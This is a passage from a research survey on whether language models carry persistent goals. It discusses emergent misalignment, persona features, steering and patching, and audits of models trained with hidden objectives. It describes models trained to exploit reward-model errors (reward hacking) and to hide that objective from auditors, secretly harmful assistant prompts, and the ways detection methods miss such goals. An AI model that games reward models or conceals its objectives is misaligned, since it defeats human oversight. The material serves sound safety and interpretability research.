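The best-known inherited feature comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, a post-trained model, to give wrong car maintenance advice. When a user asked the resulting model for ten ways to make money quickly, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

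To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 questions, ranked the features by how much more active they were in the misaligned versions, and steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. The feature that affected misalignment most was one they named the "toxic persona".

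Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers in the style of a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their bad behavior. In pretraining documents, the feature is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a role.

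Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning amplified the ones who would plausibly give such advice. The other features fit this account. Several concern sarcasm, and steering with one of those made GPT-4o state falsehoods, whereas steering with the toxic persona feature made it recommend crimes without getting more facts wrong. Each feature seems to make the model write like a kind of speaker with a set of habits, and none looks like a single objective behind all the bad behavior.

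The result shows how a character's trait might start to look like a persistent goal. In the original GPT-4o, the toxic persona is active mostly when a villain appears in the text. After fine-tuning, it is also more active on ordinary questions. But all 44 questions were addressed to the Assistant, so they don't show whether a kind character in one of the model's stories would also start recommending crimes. Without that comparison, the simplest reading is that fine-tuning made the Assistant a worse character.

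Wang and colleagues infer that the feature is inherited from pretraining because certain pretraining passages activate it, but they steered only post-trained models, so the evidence is incomplete. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the link to pretraining. In four models with public weights, steering single features raised misalignment to up to 62 per cent in previously well-behaved models and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million documents from a public pretraining corpus for the origins of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

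Base models can also represent characters who conceal what they want. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, told the post-trained Olmo 3 7B that it secretly wished to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should be helpful. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious, then used Olmo's base model to calculate how probable each remaining answer would be coming from a secretly harmful assistant and from an ordinary one.

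Over sets of 30 answers, this comparison separated the secretly harmful assistant from one without the instruction with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Amram asked the post-trained Olmo directly which assistant had written the answers, it scored 0.36. The base model had evidently learned something about how people with a secret grudge write, even when they write harmless things. A predictor with no goals could learn this about characters. The experiment does show that a goal can leave traces in wording that a reader would miss, but detecting them this way requires someone to have already guessed the goal and be able to describe it.

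### The Assistant Axis

The toxic persona is one kind of character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped several hundred characters in post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to find where the Assistant sits among them.

Lu and colleagues used a list of 275 roles, including a reviewer, a jester and a ghost. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses, and another model judged whether each response was in character. They then averaged the middle-layer activations over the responses that were in character, which gave one point per role. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these points differed most, then the next most important direction, and so on.

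In all three models, the first direction runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as analysts, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant is almost at the professional end of this direction, but well away from both ends of the other leading directions. To get a cleaner measure, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average for all the fully played roles from the average for the Assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

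Steering the models away from the Assistant along this axis made them more likely to adopt other identities. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

In the first of two tests on base models, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the responses that the post-trained version had written, and repeated the analysis. The main directions were nearly identical to those in the post-trained model. This shows that the base model distinguishes the same kinds of speaker, but the speakers, such as a bard, already had different styles in those responses. One would expect a good text predictor to represent those differences whether or not it was later trained as an assistant.

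The steering test reveals more about what the axis means before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models. The base models then completed phrases such as "My job is to", with 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant led the completions to describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious calling. For the phrase "I would describe myself as", the completions more often described the speaker as friendly, kind or helpful.

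In a base model, the axis seems to represent a helpful professional, usually a human one. Lu and colleagues suggest that post-training later adds other associations to it, such as being an AI. The base model can describe helpful people, and the axis makes them more likely to appear, but nothing in these results suggests that the model wants to be helpful.

The post-trained models can also move away from the Assistant's end of the axis, depending on the text. In long conversations, the content of the user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the axis. Coding questions kept the model close to the Assistant's end, while discussions of the user's emotional troubles or the AI's own nature moved it away.

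The axis was unlikely to reveal a persistent goal because it is the difference between the Assistant and other characters, so whatever they all share cancels out. The main directions of the character map also account for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations when the models answer ordinary users.

### What post-training adds

To find out what is new after post-training, researchers can train one dictionary on both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used a tool called a crosscoder, which represents the two models' activations on the same text as

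base ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

post-trained ≈ b′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

Each feature has the same activity f in both lines, but a separate direction for each model. If a feature's direction is close to zero in length in the base model but long in the post-trained model, post-training may have added that feature.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer, using a crosscoder with 73,728 features. With the usual penalty on activity, 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the post-trained model. But 67 per cent of these failed a check, because the base model's activations contained them too. The penalty caused this error in two ways. It sometimes shrank a weak direction to zero, as it did with the concept of strength 0.4. It also let the crosscoder split a shared concept into two entries, one for each model.

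A second crosscoder, which kept a fixed average number of features instead of using the penalty, found 134 features specific to the post-trained model (0.18 per cent of the dictionary), and only one of them failed the check. The same method found 97 such features in Llama 3.1 8B and 17 in Llama 3.2 1B. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that reserving part of the dictionary for one model in advance doesn't eliminate false candidates, because many of the reserved features still represent concepts that both models share.

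Most of the new features that Minder and colleagues describe relate to being an assistant. Some are active on requests that the model should refuse, and others when the user has said something false or specified the answer's length. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" About 40 per cent are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When the researchers steered the model with a refusal feature and asked how to make cheese, it began by saying that it couldn't provide instructions but then gave some.

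These few features have a large effect on the model's predictions. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features most specific to the post-trained model, added the more specific half to the base model's activations, and ran this hybrid through the rest of the post-trained model. Over the first few words of a response, adding these features closed half of the gap between the hybrid's predictions and the post-trained model's. Adding the less specific half closed 6 per cent. A low count is therefore a poor guide to how much post-training changes, and one new feature could in principle carry a new goal.

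Other parts of the dictionary are more relevant to a goal that begins in pretraining. If post-training removed the goal, it might appear among the five features that the second crosscoder found only in the base model. If the goal survived, it would be among the 62,373 features that the two models share. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the new features and left both of these groups largely unexplored. Their method also can't distinguish a concept that post-training created from an old one that has become active in different situations, so an inherited trait could be mistaken for a new one.

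### What the dictionaries leave out

The second crosscoder's copies accounted for about 88 per cent of the variation in the activations. The other 12 per cent also carried some of the difference between the two models' behavior. Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid only the part of the post-trained activations that the crosscoder had failed to copy. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap between the models than the copied part did. The copied part was far better only for the first few words, which establish whether the response is a refusal or how it begins.

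A small goal could easily fit into 12 per cent of the activations. The goal that added 0.5 to each mayor's log-odds of building a library would need only a weak signal when the mayor chose, and the autoencoder's training doesn't reward it for preserving a weak signal that matters later. Searching the dictionary can therefore reveal a goal, but if someone read every entry and found none, much of the network would still be unexamined.

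Marks and colleagues also worry that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a model learns from scratch in post-training. If so, the evidence that post-trained models mostly reuse old concepts would partly reflect which features researchers can interpret (a streetlight effect). The new features in Gemma are weak evidence against this, since they were easy to interpret. But they are only the ones a dictionary isolated, so they don't show whether the other new features are as easy to interpret.

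The same worry applies within a base model. People have written a lot about ambition and cruelty, so a labelling model will easily recognise those features. A preference for text that is easy to predict, such as the goal that turns a story into a chant, has no familiar name. The labelling model might label its feature "repeated phrases", and a researcher looking for sinister motives would probably overlook it.

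### Predicting a coin

Marks and colleagues also ran a test that uses only the models' written output, so it needs no dictionary. A user tells the Assistant that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the Assistant must do. In the lead example, heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The user's message breaks off just after "it came up", and the model has to continue it.

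Researchers paired each of five tasks that the Assistant likes with each of five that it dislikes, and assigned each pair to heads and tails both ways, which made 50 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, favored the side with the liked task throughout the set. On one prompt, it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Its base model typically gave each side about a 50 per cent probability.

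In the stories about mayors, it was difficult to estimate a character's own tastes. The coin avoids this problem because a fair coin has a known probability, which the user's wishes don't affect. Any consistent bias must therefore have another source. In the lead example, the bias in log-odds is ln(88/1), or about 4.5, which is nine times the shift that the hidden goal caused in the mayor stories.

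Because the base model saw the same prompts and showed no such tilt, this preference probably arose in post-training. It also affects text outside the Assistant's turns. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out that standard post-training calculates its loss only on the Assistant's words, so the model gets no direct training in what users write. That study repeated the test on other models, using pairs of harmless and harmful tasks. In all six instruction-tuned cases, the Assistant's preference between two tasks helped predict how far the coin would tilt.

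A preference of the Assistant's that still has an effect when somebody else is speaking has one feature of a persistent goal. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view holds. It may have learned to expect stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters and texts without any agent causing this. They don't think the result is strong evidence for any one of these over the others.

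The possible leak doesn't affect all of the model's output. When Marks and colleagues gave the post-trained Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it treated the words as part of a programmer's notebook file and completed the file's code instead of writing a poem, much as a base model might. They count this as evidence against the stronger shoggoth views, because in typical cases like this one they see no more sign of a coherent goal than in a base model.

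The base model's even split on the coin flips shows only that it lacks the Assistant's preferences about the tasks tested, because the researchers chose tasks that the Assistant likes or dislikes. A base model that consistently favored libraries would also have come out at about 50 per cent, since none of the coin flips involved libraries.

Researchers could adapt the test by having a coin toss decide between many kinds of outcome in documents about many kinds of people. For example, a parish council might toss a coin to choose between a library and a car park, with a librarian in the chair in one version and a motorist in another. Dry records would work better than fiction, where coin tosses tend to serve the plot. If the library kept winning regardless of who was in the chair and which side of the coin it was assigned, a base rate would be a less convincing explanation than usual, because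 real coin tosses favour neither building. But an even split would not rule out a goal that works only through characters' decisions, since no character decides how a coin lands.

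## Does changing a suspected goal inside a network change what it pursues?

Coin tosses and probes can suggest that a model leans towards some outcome. To find out which part of the network produces the leaning, researchers have to change different parts and see whether the leaning changes.

Steering along a direction thought to represent a goal shows only that the direction can change the model's choices, while ablating it tests whether the model relies on that direction.

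Activation patching, used in the chess and rhyme experiments, also tests whether a model relies on particular activations, but it replaces them with values from another real run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of copying one component's activations from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", the component probably helps it recall where a landmark is.

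All of these tests can mislead. Makelov and colleagues note that when researchers remove a component, normally inactive parts of the network may take over its function, so the removal can have no effect even though the model was using the component. The effect of steering can also depend on context. In post-trained Gemma, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that, when added in an empty conversation, made the model more likely to answer "yes" to factual questions. After a conversation about chakras, adding the same direction made it more likely to answer "no" to questions on that subject.

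Patching has a particular weakness when the goal never varies. To patch a single direction v from run A into run B, a researcher changes B's activations to

h + (p_A − p_B)v

where h is B's original activations, and p_A and p_B measure how far each run's activations extend along v. If the goal has the same value in every story, p_A equals p_B and the patch does nothing. Patching between stories can change how the model rates the library and the car park, but not a constant standard behind those ratings. To change the standard, the researcher has to set its value by hand or take it from a different model.

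### What a persistent goal predicts

Removing the hidden goal should lower the chance of a library from 92 to 88 per cent in the story about the teacher, from 62 to 50 per cent in the one about the clerk, and from 18 to 12 per cent in the one about the motorist. Reversing the goal, so that it subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds instead of adding 0.5, should lower the chances further, to 82, 38 and 8 per cent.

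All three mayors move the same way, which would not happen if the edit only damaged the network by halving every log-odds and making the characters less distinct. In that case, the teacher's chance of choosing a library would fall to 78 per cent, but the motorist's would rise to 32 per cent.

A uniform shift under steering is weaker evidence of a shared goal. Gilg and colleagues could steer all of Gemma's characters with one direction. This suggests that the characters share machinery for making choices, but not that they share a goal. Removing that direction changed almost none of their choices.

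If the model has a persistent goal, it should also pursue the new outcome as competently as it pursued the old one. Suppose the researcher reverses the goal and the council in the story then vetoes the car park. The model should continue the story with another way of getting one. If the edit only makes the characters talk about cars, or makes the story incoherent, it hasn't redirected a goal.

### Retargeting the search

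In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) proposed making AI systems safe by changing the goal inside the network. His strategy, "Just Retarget the Search", assumes that a network has internal concepts close to human ones and solves problems with a general search that accepts different targets. Researchers would find the concept they want the AI to pursue, find the search, and set that concept as its target.

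Commenters doubted that a trained network would contain such a search. One argued that a model might consider only ten plans before choosing, so it would do most of its work generating those ten, and changing the final choice wouldn't help much. Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine. If someone changed its aim from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its shortcuts for judging positions would no longer work, because they estimate the chance of winning.

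Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a square is a useful guide to reaching any square. He also pointed out that people apply the same problem-solving ability to different jobs, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and writing public explanations of grants. He would change only the "outermost call" of the search, so that the AI could still set itself subgoals.

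If a base model takes its targets from the text, a new prompt is enough to retarget it. Wentworth's proposal is relevant to persistent goals only if something higher-level than those targets stays the same across prompts.

### A mouse and its cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through mazes. The network, which isn't a language model, learned by reinforcement learning in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Predictions based on three distances within the maze were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The network's goal therefore depends partly on the situation, unlike a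 persistent goal.

Each channel in the network is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels were active where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely move changed at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. It changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

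Mini and colleagues then edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. They measured this by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path to each target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-move averages, so a mouse with a 0.647 chance of making the right move at each step would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1 per cent of the time.

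The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also find cheese in ways the edits didn't affect. A persistent goal in a language model could be just as spread out, in which case removing one direction would leave most of it in place.

The edits may also have changed a belief rather than a goal. After an edit, the network behaved as if the cheese were in the new place, but so would a mouse that still wanted cheese and was wrong about where it was. In the mayor stories, an edit could redirect every mayor by making the model treat the car park as a library, without changing the goal.

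The researchers also steered the network with a "cheese vector", which they made by subtracting its activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, often with the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it did nothing. A vector for the top-right corner worked only when they added it. If these vectors controlled how strongly the network pursued each goal, we would expect both adding and subtracting them to work.

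*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) comes closer to editing what counts as success. It studies an agent that receives its goal as an input and moves towards places whose internal representation resembles that of the goal. When the researchers made one patch of the environment match the goal's representation, the agent often detoured into it, even on runs where it later reached the real goal.

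### An agent with reflexes

The Sokoban edits changed a network's route but not its goal. Bush, who led that work, later looked for goals to edit in an agent that played a more open-ended game, and described the search in *Searching for Goals*. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters.

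Probes predicted the agent's likely goals accurately, but probes that read only the agent's view of the game did just as well. The first probes' accuracy was therefore no evidence that the agent represented its goals separately from what it could see. Steering the agent with the first probes' directions didn't make it pursue other goals.

Bush then trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows, and with a penalty that kept most weights close to their old values. Bush copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough to make the original agent match the retrained copy on the new objective.

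Bush concludes that the agent has reflexes that are at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-range reasoning. The copied weights may only strengthen habits such as approaching a nearby cow. Each objective also seemed to have its own weights, so there was no single place to write in an arbitrary goal. The experiment shows where further training can put a new objective, but the agent's original objective may have been stored elsewhere, or the agent may not have had one.

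### Edits that create their own effect

An edit can also work by making a network do something it doesn't normally do. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, stores the three values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output is x. Only the third value carries the input to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero.

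Suppose a researcher patches the direction that mixes the first two values equally, from a run with x = 7 into a run with x = 3. The stored values change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The patch has exactly the same effect on the output as replacing the third value, although it leaves that value unchanged. The difference in the first value between the two runs determines the size of the patch, which changes the output through the normally unused second value.

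Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a base model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. The researchers trained a direction in one component of layer 8 to encode the order in which the names first appear. Patching in the direction's value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order removed 46.7 per cent of the model's log-odds preference for the right name. Patching the whole component, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect later layers, patching it removed 13.5 per cent of the preference.

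A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, did much better. When the researchers patched it, the model on average preferred the wrong name, though less strongly than it had preferred the right one. This was still true after they removed the part of the direction that later layers can't easily read. They conclude that patching can find directions the model really uses, but that a change in the output isn't enough to identify them.

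Other researchers dispute that the first direction activated an unused pathway. A component might instead contain two active parts that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because many components would need such a pair.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general reason why part of a state can have a bigger effect than the whole. They prove that, as a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, apparently the base version, patching a direction trained to change the model's answer moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire final state. Much of this excess arose because the training objective kept rewarding bigger effects. When they instead trained directions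 to match the effect of replacing the entire state, most of the excess disappeared.

A researcher who trains a direction to make every mayor prefer the car park may therefore succeed whether or not the model has a goal. One safeguard is to distrust directions that barely vary between inputs but change the output when set to a new value, though a persistent goal also fits that description. Setting the suspected direction to zero can help distinguish an unused direction from a goal. In the small network, the unused value is already zero, so this changes nothing. If a constant goal has a value other than zero, setting it to zero should shift every mayor's choice.

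### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sometimes researchers want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, such as "add a fixed preference for libraries to the mayor's own taste". They look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If changing the activations mapped to a variable always affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

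Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function, because any algorithm for a task can then match any network that performs it. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. Roughly, a flexible enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activations that produce that answer.

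They also trained such maps, and on a task like the one with Mary and John, a nonlinear map matched an algorithm to untrained Pythia models with random weights with 100 per cent accuracy. In the mayor stories, a model with a hidden goal and a predictor with a base rate gave exactly the same output. With an unrestricted map, a researcher could match either explanation to the same network.

Restricting the map makes the test informative again. Sutter and colleagues found that a complex nonlinear map scored almost perfectly on the 410-million-parameter Pythia at every stage of pretraining, even before the model could do the task. A linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, did well only as the model improved. Testing on new inputs also helps, because maps trained on one set of names did badly on names they hadn't seen. An edit to a real goal should likewise work on new characters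 and buildings.

One reason to prefer linear maps is that information they can read is probably easy for later parts of the network to read too, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). At the time, its authors knew of no pretrained language model that represented a causal variable nonlinearly, although some small recurrent networks do. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the preference, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. A linear search would also miss any goal that a network represented nonlinearly.

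### Readable before causal

A direction that a probe finds early in pretraining may not control anything yet. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested Pythia base models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in pretraining, using narrow tasks with a fixed answer format. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could identify the relevant variable almost perfectly at every size. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage, steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect compared with random directions. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering pushed the answer the wrong way.

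Xun describes this as a lag, in which representations become readable before they become causal. However, steering had no clear effect in the fully trained models either, so the results are better evidence of a gap between readability and causal effect than of a delay. A model has barely learned to write by step 1,000, and the probes may have been detecting something simple about the prompt. Xun edited only one place in the network at a time, and the measurements were about eight times noisier in the largest model than in the smallest. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

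Steering worked much earlier in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. The researchers had checkpoints of the base model OLMo-3-7B continue text about a character who intended to cause harm in one version and did not in another. They computed the difference between the average activations for the two versions, then added it as a direction while the same checkpoint continued neutral prompts. This could make the text more evil after only about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, whereas a direction for humor barely worked by the end of pretraining.

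The two studies used different tasks and methods, so they don't necessarily conflict. A probe is trained to find whatever best separates two sets of examples, which may have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) supports this explanation. Restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers made them much better for steering, and often about as good as directions found by subtracting averages. Their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent.

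### The missing experiment on base models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that removes or replaces a suspected goal in a base model and checks whether different characters' choices all move the same way. The steering of OLMo-3-7B is probably the closest, but it changed a trait such as cruelty, and the researchers found the steering direction by contrasting two kinds of character, which would cancel out any goal the characters shared. Arghal and colleagues looked for a goal's location in a language model's activations, but the model was post-trained and the goal came from the prompt.

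A researcher attempting the experiment would first need a goal to test. Mini and colleagues knew that their network had learned to find cheese, and Bush chose the new rewards. Nobody chooses a goal for a base model, so the researcher might start with a direction that predicts the average preferences of many characters. If removing that direction had no effect, the model might have no such goal, or the direction might be the wrong one.

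## Can these tools find a goal that researchers have planted?

When a method finds no goal in a base model, either the model has none or the method missed it. Researchers can test a method by training a goal into a model and checking whether people who don't know the goal can use the method to find it. They call such models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. If a method can't find a planted goal, its failure to find one in an ordinary model means very little. Success is reassuring only to the extent that the planted goal resembles the one people are worried about.

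### A secret objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known test, in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), uses a weakness in post-training. Developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate human judgments and score the Assistant's replies. The language model then learns to write replies that score well, so it may learn to exploit any systematic errors in the reward model.

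The researchers invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents, written by a language model, that presented the errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them in its replies. The resulting model also exploited the other five, as well as new errors that it learned about only during testing. These behaviors were connected only by the belief that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model's objective was to get high scores from reward models. At first the model readily disclosed this objective, so they also trained it not to, partly by teaching it that reward models give such disclosures low scores.

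Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three had a representative sample of its training data, and the fourth had none. After an open-ended investigation period, the organisers showed every team one of the 52 behaviors and asked what caused it and which other behaviors had the same cause. Only the three teams with data answered correctly.

The teams chatted with the model, catalogued its quirks, and asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also started its reply with words from a supposed hidden scratchpad, and the model sometimes continued by writing that it should not mention reward models. But the breakthrough was finding the few training documents about reward-model errors. A team could then read the list of errors or ask the model to describe them as fully as it could.

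The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes to find the planted goal. The researcher gave the model the prompt "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active. One was most active on the documents about reward models. Anthropic later found these documents just as well without the autoencoder, by searching the training data for passages similar in meaning to the prompt.

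The autoencoder was more useful when the search started from a quirk. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe found only more recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking, and switching them on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Anthropic concluded that the work did not settle whether interpretability helps in practical audits. A detection rate is also hard to estimate from four teams, especially when all three successes relied on documents that described the model's motive, and there is no reason to expect such documents for a goal formed in pretraining.

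Software agents can repeat the exercise many times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved it in 13 per cent of runs. When a second process combined the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The researchers had used the same exercise while developing the agent, so both rates may be lower for other models.

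### Whose goal was it?

The planted goal was mostly tied to the Assistant. Anthropic researchers who later traced the model's internal mechanisms found a feature for the fictional reward-model errors. It was active on all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as a conversation between a person and an assistant, but on only one without that format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability that the model would add a rhyme about the task to a finished poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. The model had never been trained to add such rhymes, so the edit seems to have weakened a general objective and not just a habit.

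The model could also reveal the secret when it wrote for other speakers. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the original rates. Information about reward-model errors appeared in 1.2 per cent of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4 per cent when it continued a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely. These results show only that other speakers had access to the Assistant's knowledge, not that they would act to please a reward model, for example that a cook in one of the model's stories would put chocolate in her omelette for that reason.

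The exercise therefore tests whether researchers can find a character's goal. They could compare text in the Assistant's turns, where the goal was active, with other text, where it mostly wasn't. They could not make this comparison if the goal were persistent.

In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model. After they trained the model not to confess the objective, neither the user's turns nor the third-person text revealed it. They then looked at the 20 features most active at the start of the Assistant's turn, using an autoencoder that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. One feature was active when the model exploited several of the errors, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films, and on the documents that described those errors. But in the original Llama, this feature was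 active mainly on chemistry and other technical writing. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they aren't sure that finding this feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

### Traces in the first few words

Planted goals may also be unusually easy to find because of how researchers plant them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give bad advice, to hide a word in a guessing game or, in one case, to express a love of cats.

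The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after its fine-tuning, and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each token position j, they calculated

δⱼ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

To find out what δ meant, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and noted which words became likely. They also used δ to steer the fine-tuned model while it answered ordinary requests. The cat-loving model had been trained only on sequences of numbers, but its δ made "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" likely. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began with "a cozy cat coffee".

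An agent based on GPT-5 then used these results to guess what each model had learned. It could ask the models up to five questions, and identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the organisms and most of the details for 30 per cent. The best agent without the activation results could ask 50 questions, but identified the subject for only 39 per cent and most of the details for 1 per cent. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, naming the topic counted as a success, so the 91 per cent is not a detection rate for goals.

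The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning documents share a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values, predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse and, in two of three models, predictions of ordinary text got better. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for identifying the broad subject. Mixing also sometimes made the model learn the false facts less well. Broad post-training left few or no detectable traces.

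A goal that emerged from pretraining would have developed on extremely varied text, so it seems more likely to resemble the broad case, where the method found almost nothing, than the narrow one, where it worked well.

### When there is no earlier model

The method also needs a version of the model from before the goal existed, though not necessarily the immediate predecessor. In a test on ten of the organisms, Minder and colleagues subtracted the base model's activations instead of the post-trained model's, and the agent did about as well. The planted material was evidently distinctive enough to show up among the changes from post-training. But the base model still predated the planting, and a goal that formed in pretraining would already be in it.

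Checkpoints saved during pretraining are one possible substitute. Suppose the goal adds a constant vector k to the finished base model's activations and k₀ to the checkpoint's. Subtracting the averages gives

(v − v₀) + (k − k₀)

where v and v₀ are the averages of everything else in the activations. In a late checkpoint, k₀ may be almost equal to k, so the goal cancels out. In an early one, k₀ may be close to zero, but the difference v − v₀ then includes most of what the model has learned about language and the world. A goal that formed suddenly would be easier to find, because researchers could compare checkpoints from just before and just after it appeared. The cruelty directions that transferred between OLMo checkpoints suggest that some directions keep their meaning for long enough to make this worth trying.

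The other possible substitute is a base model that someone trained independently. Its activations use different directions, so a researcher would first have to fit a map between the two models on the same texts, such as

h ≈ Mh′ + c

where h and h′ are the two models' activations, M is a matrix and c is a constant vector. If only the first model has the goal, k ends up in c. So does every other difference between the models' averages, and most of those would have nothing to do with goals. If pretraining tends to produce the same goal in every model, both models will have it and the comparison may hide it. A model trained on very different text might lack the goal, but it would also differ in many more ways.

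No one appears to have tested either substitute on a planted goal. Researchers could start by withholding an existing organism's original model from the agent and measuring how much worse the agent does with a checkpoint or an unrelated model.

### Turning activations into text

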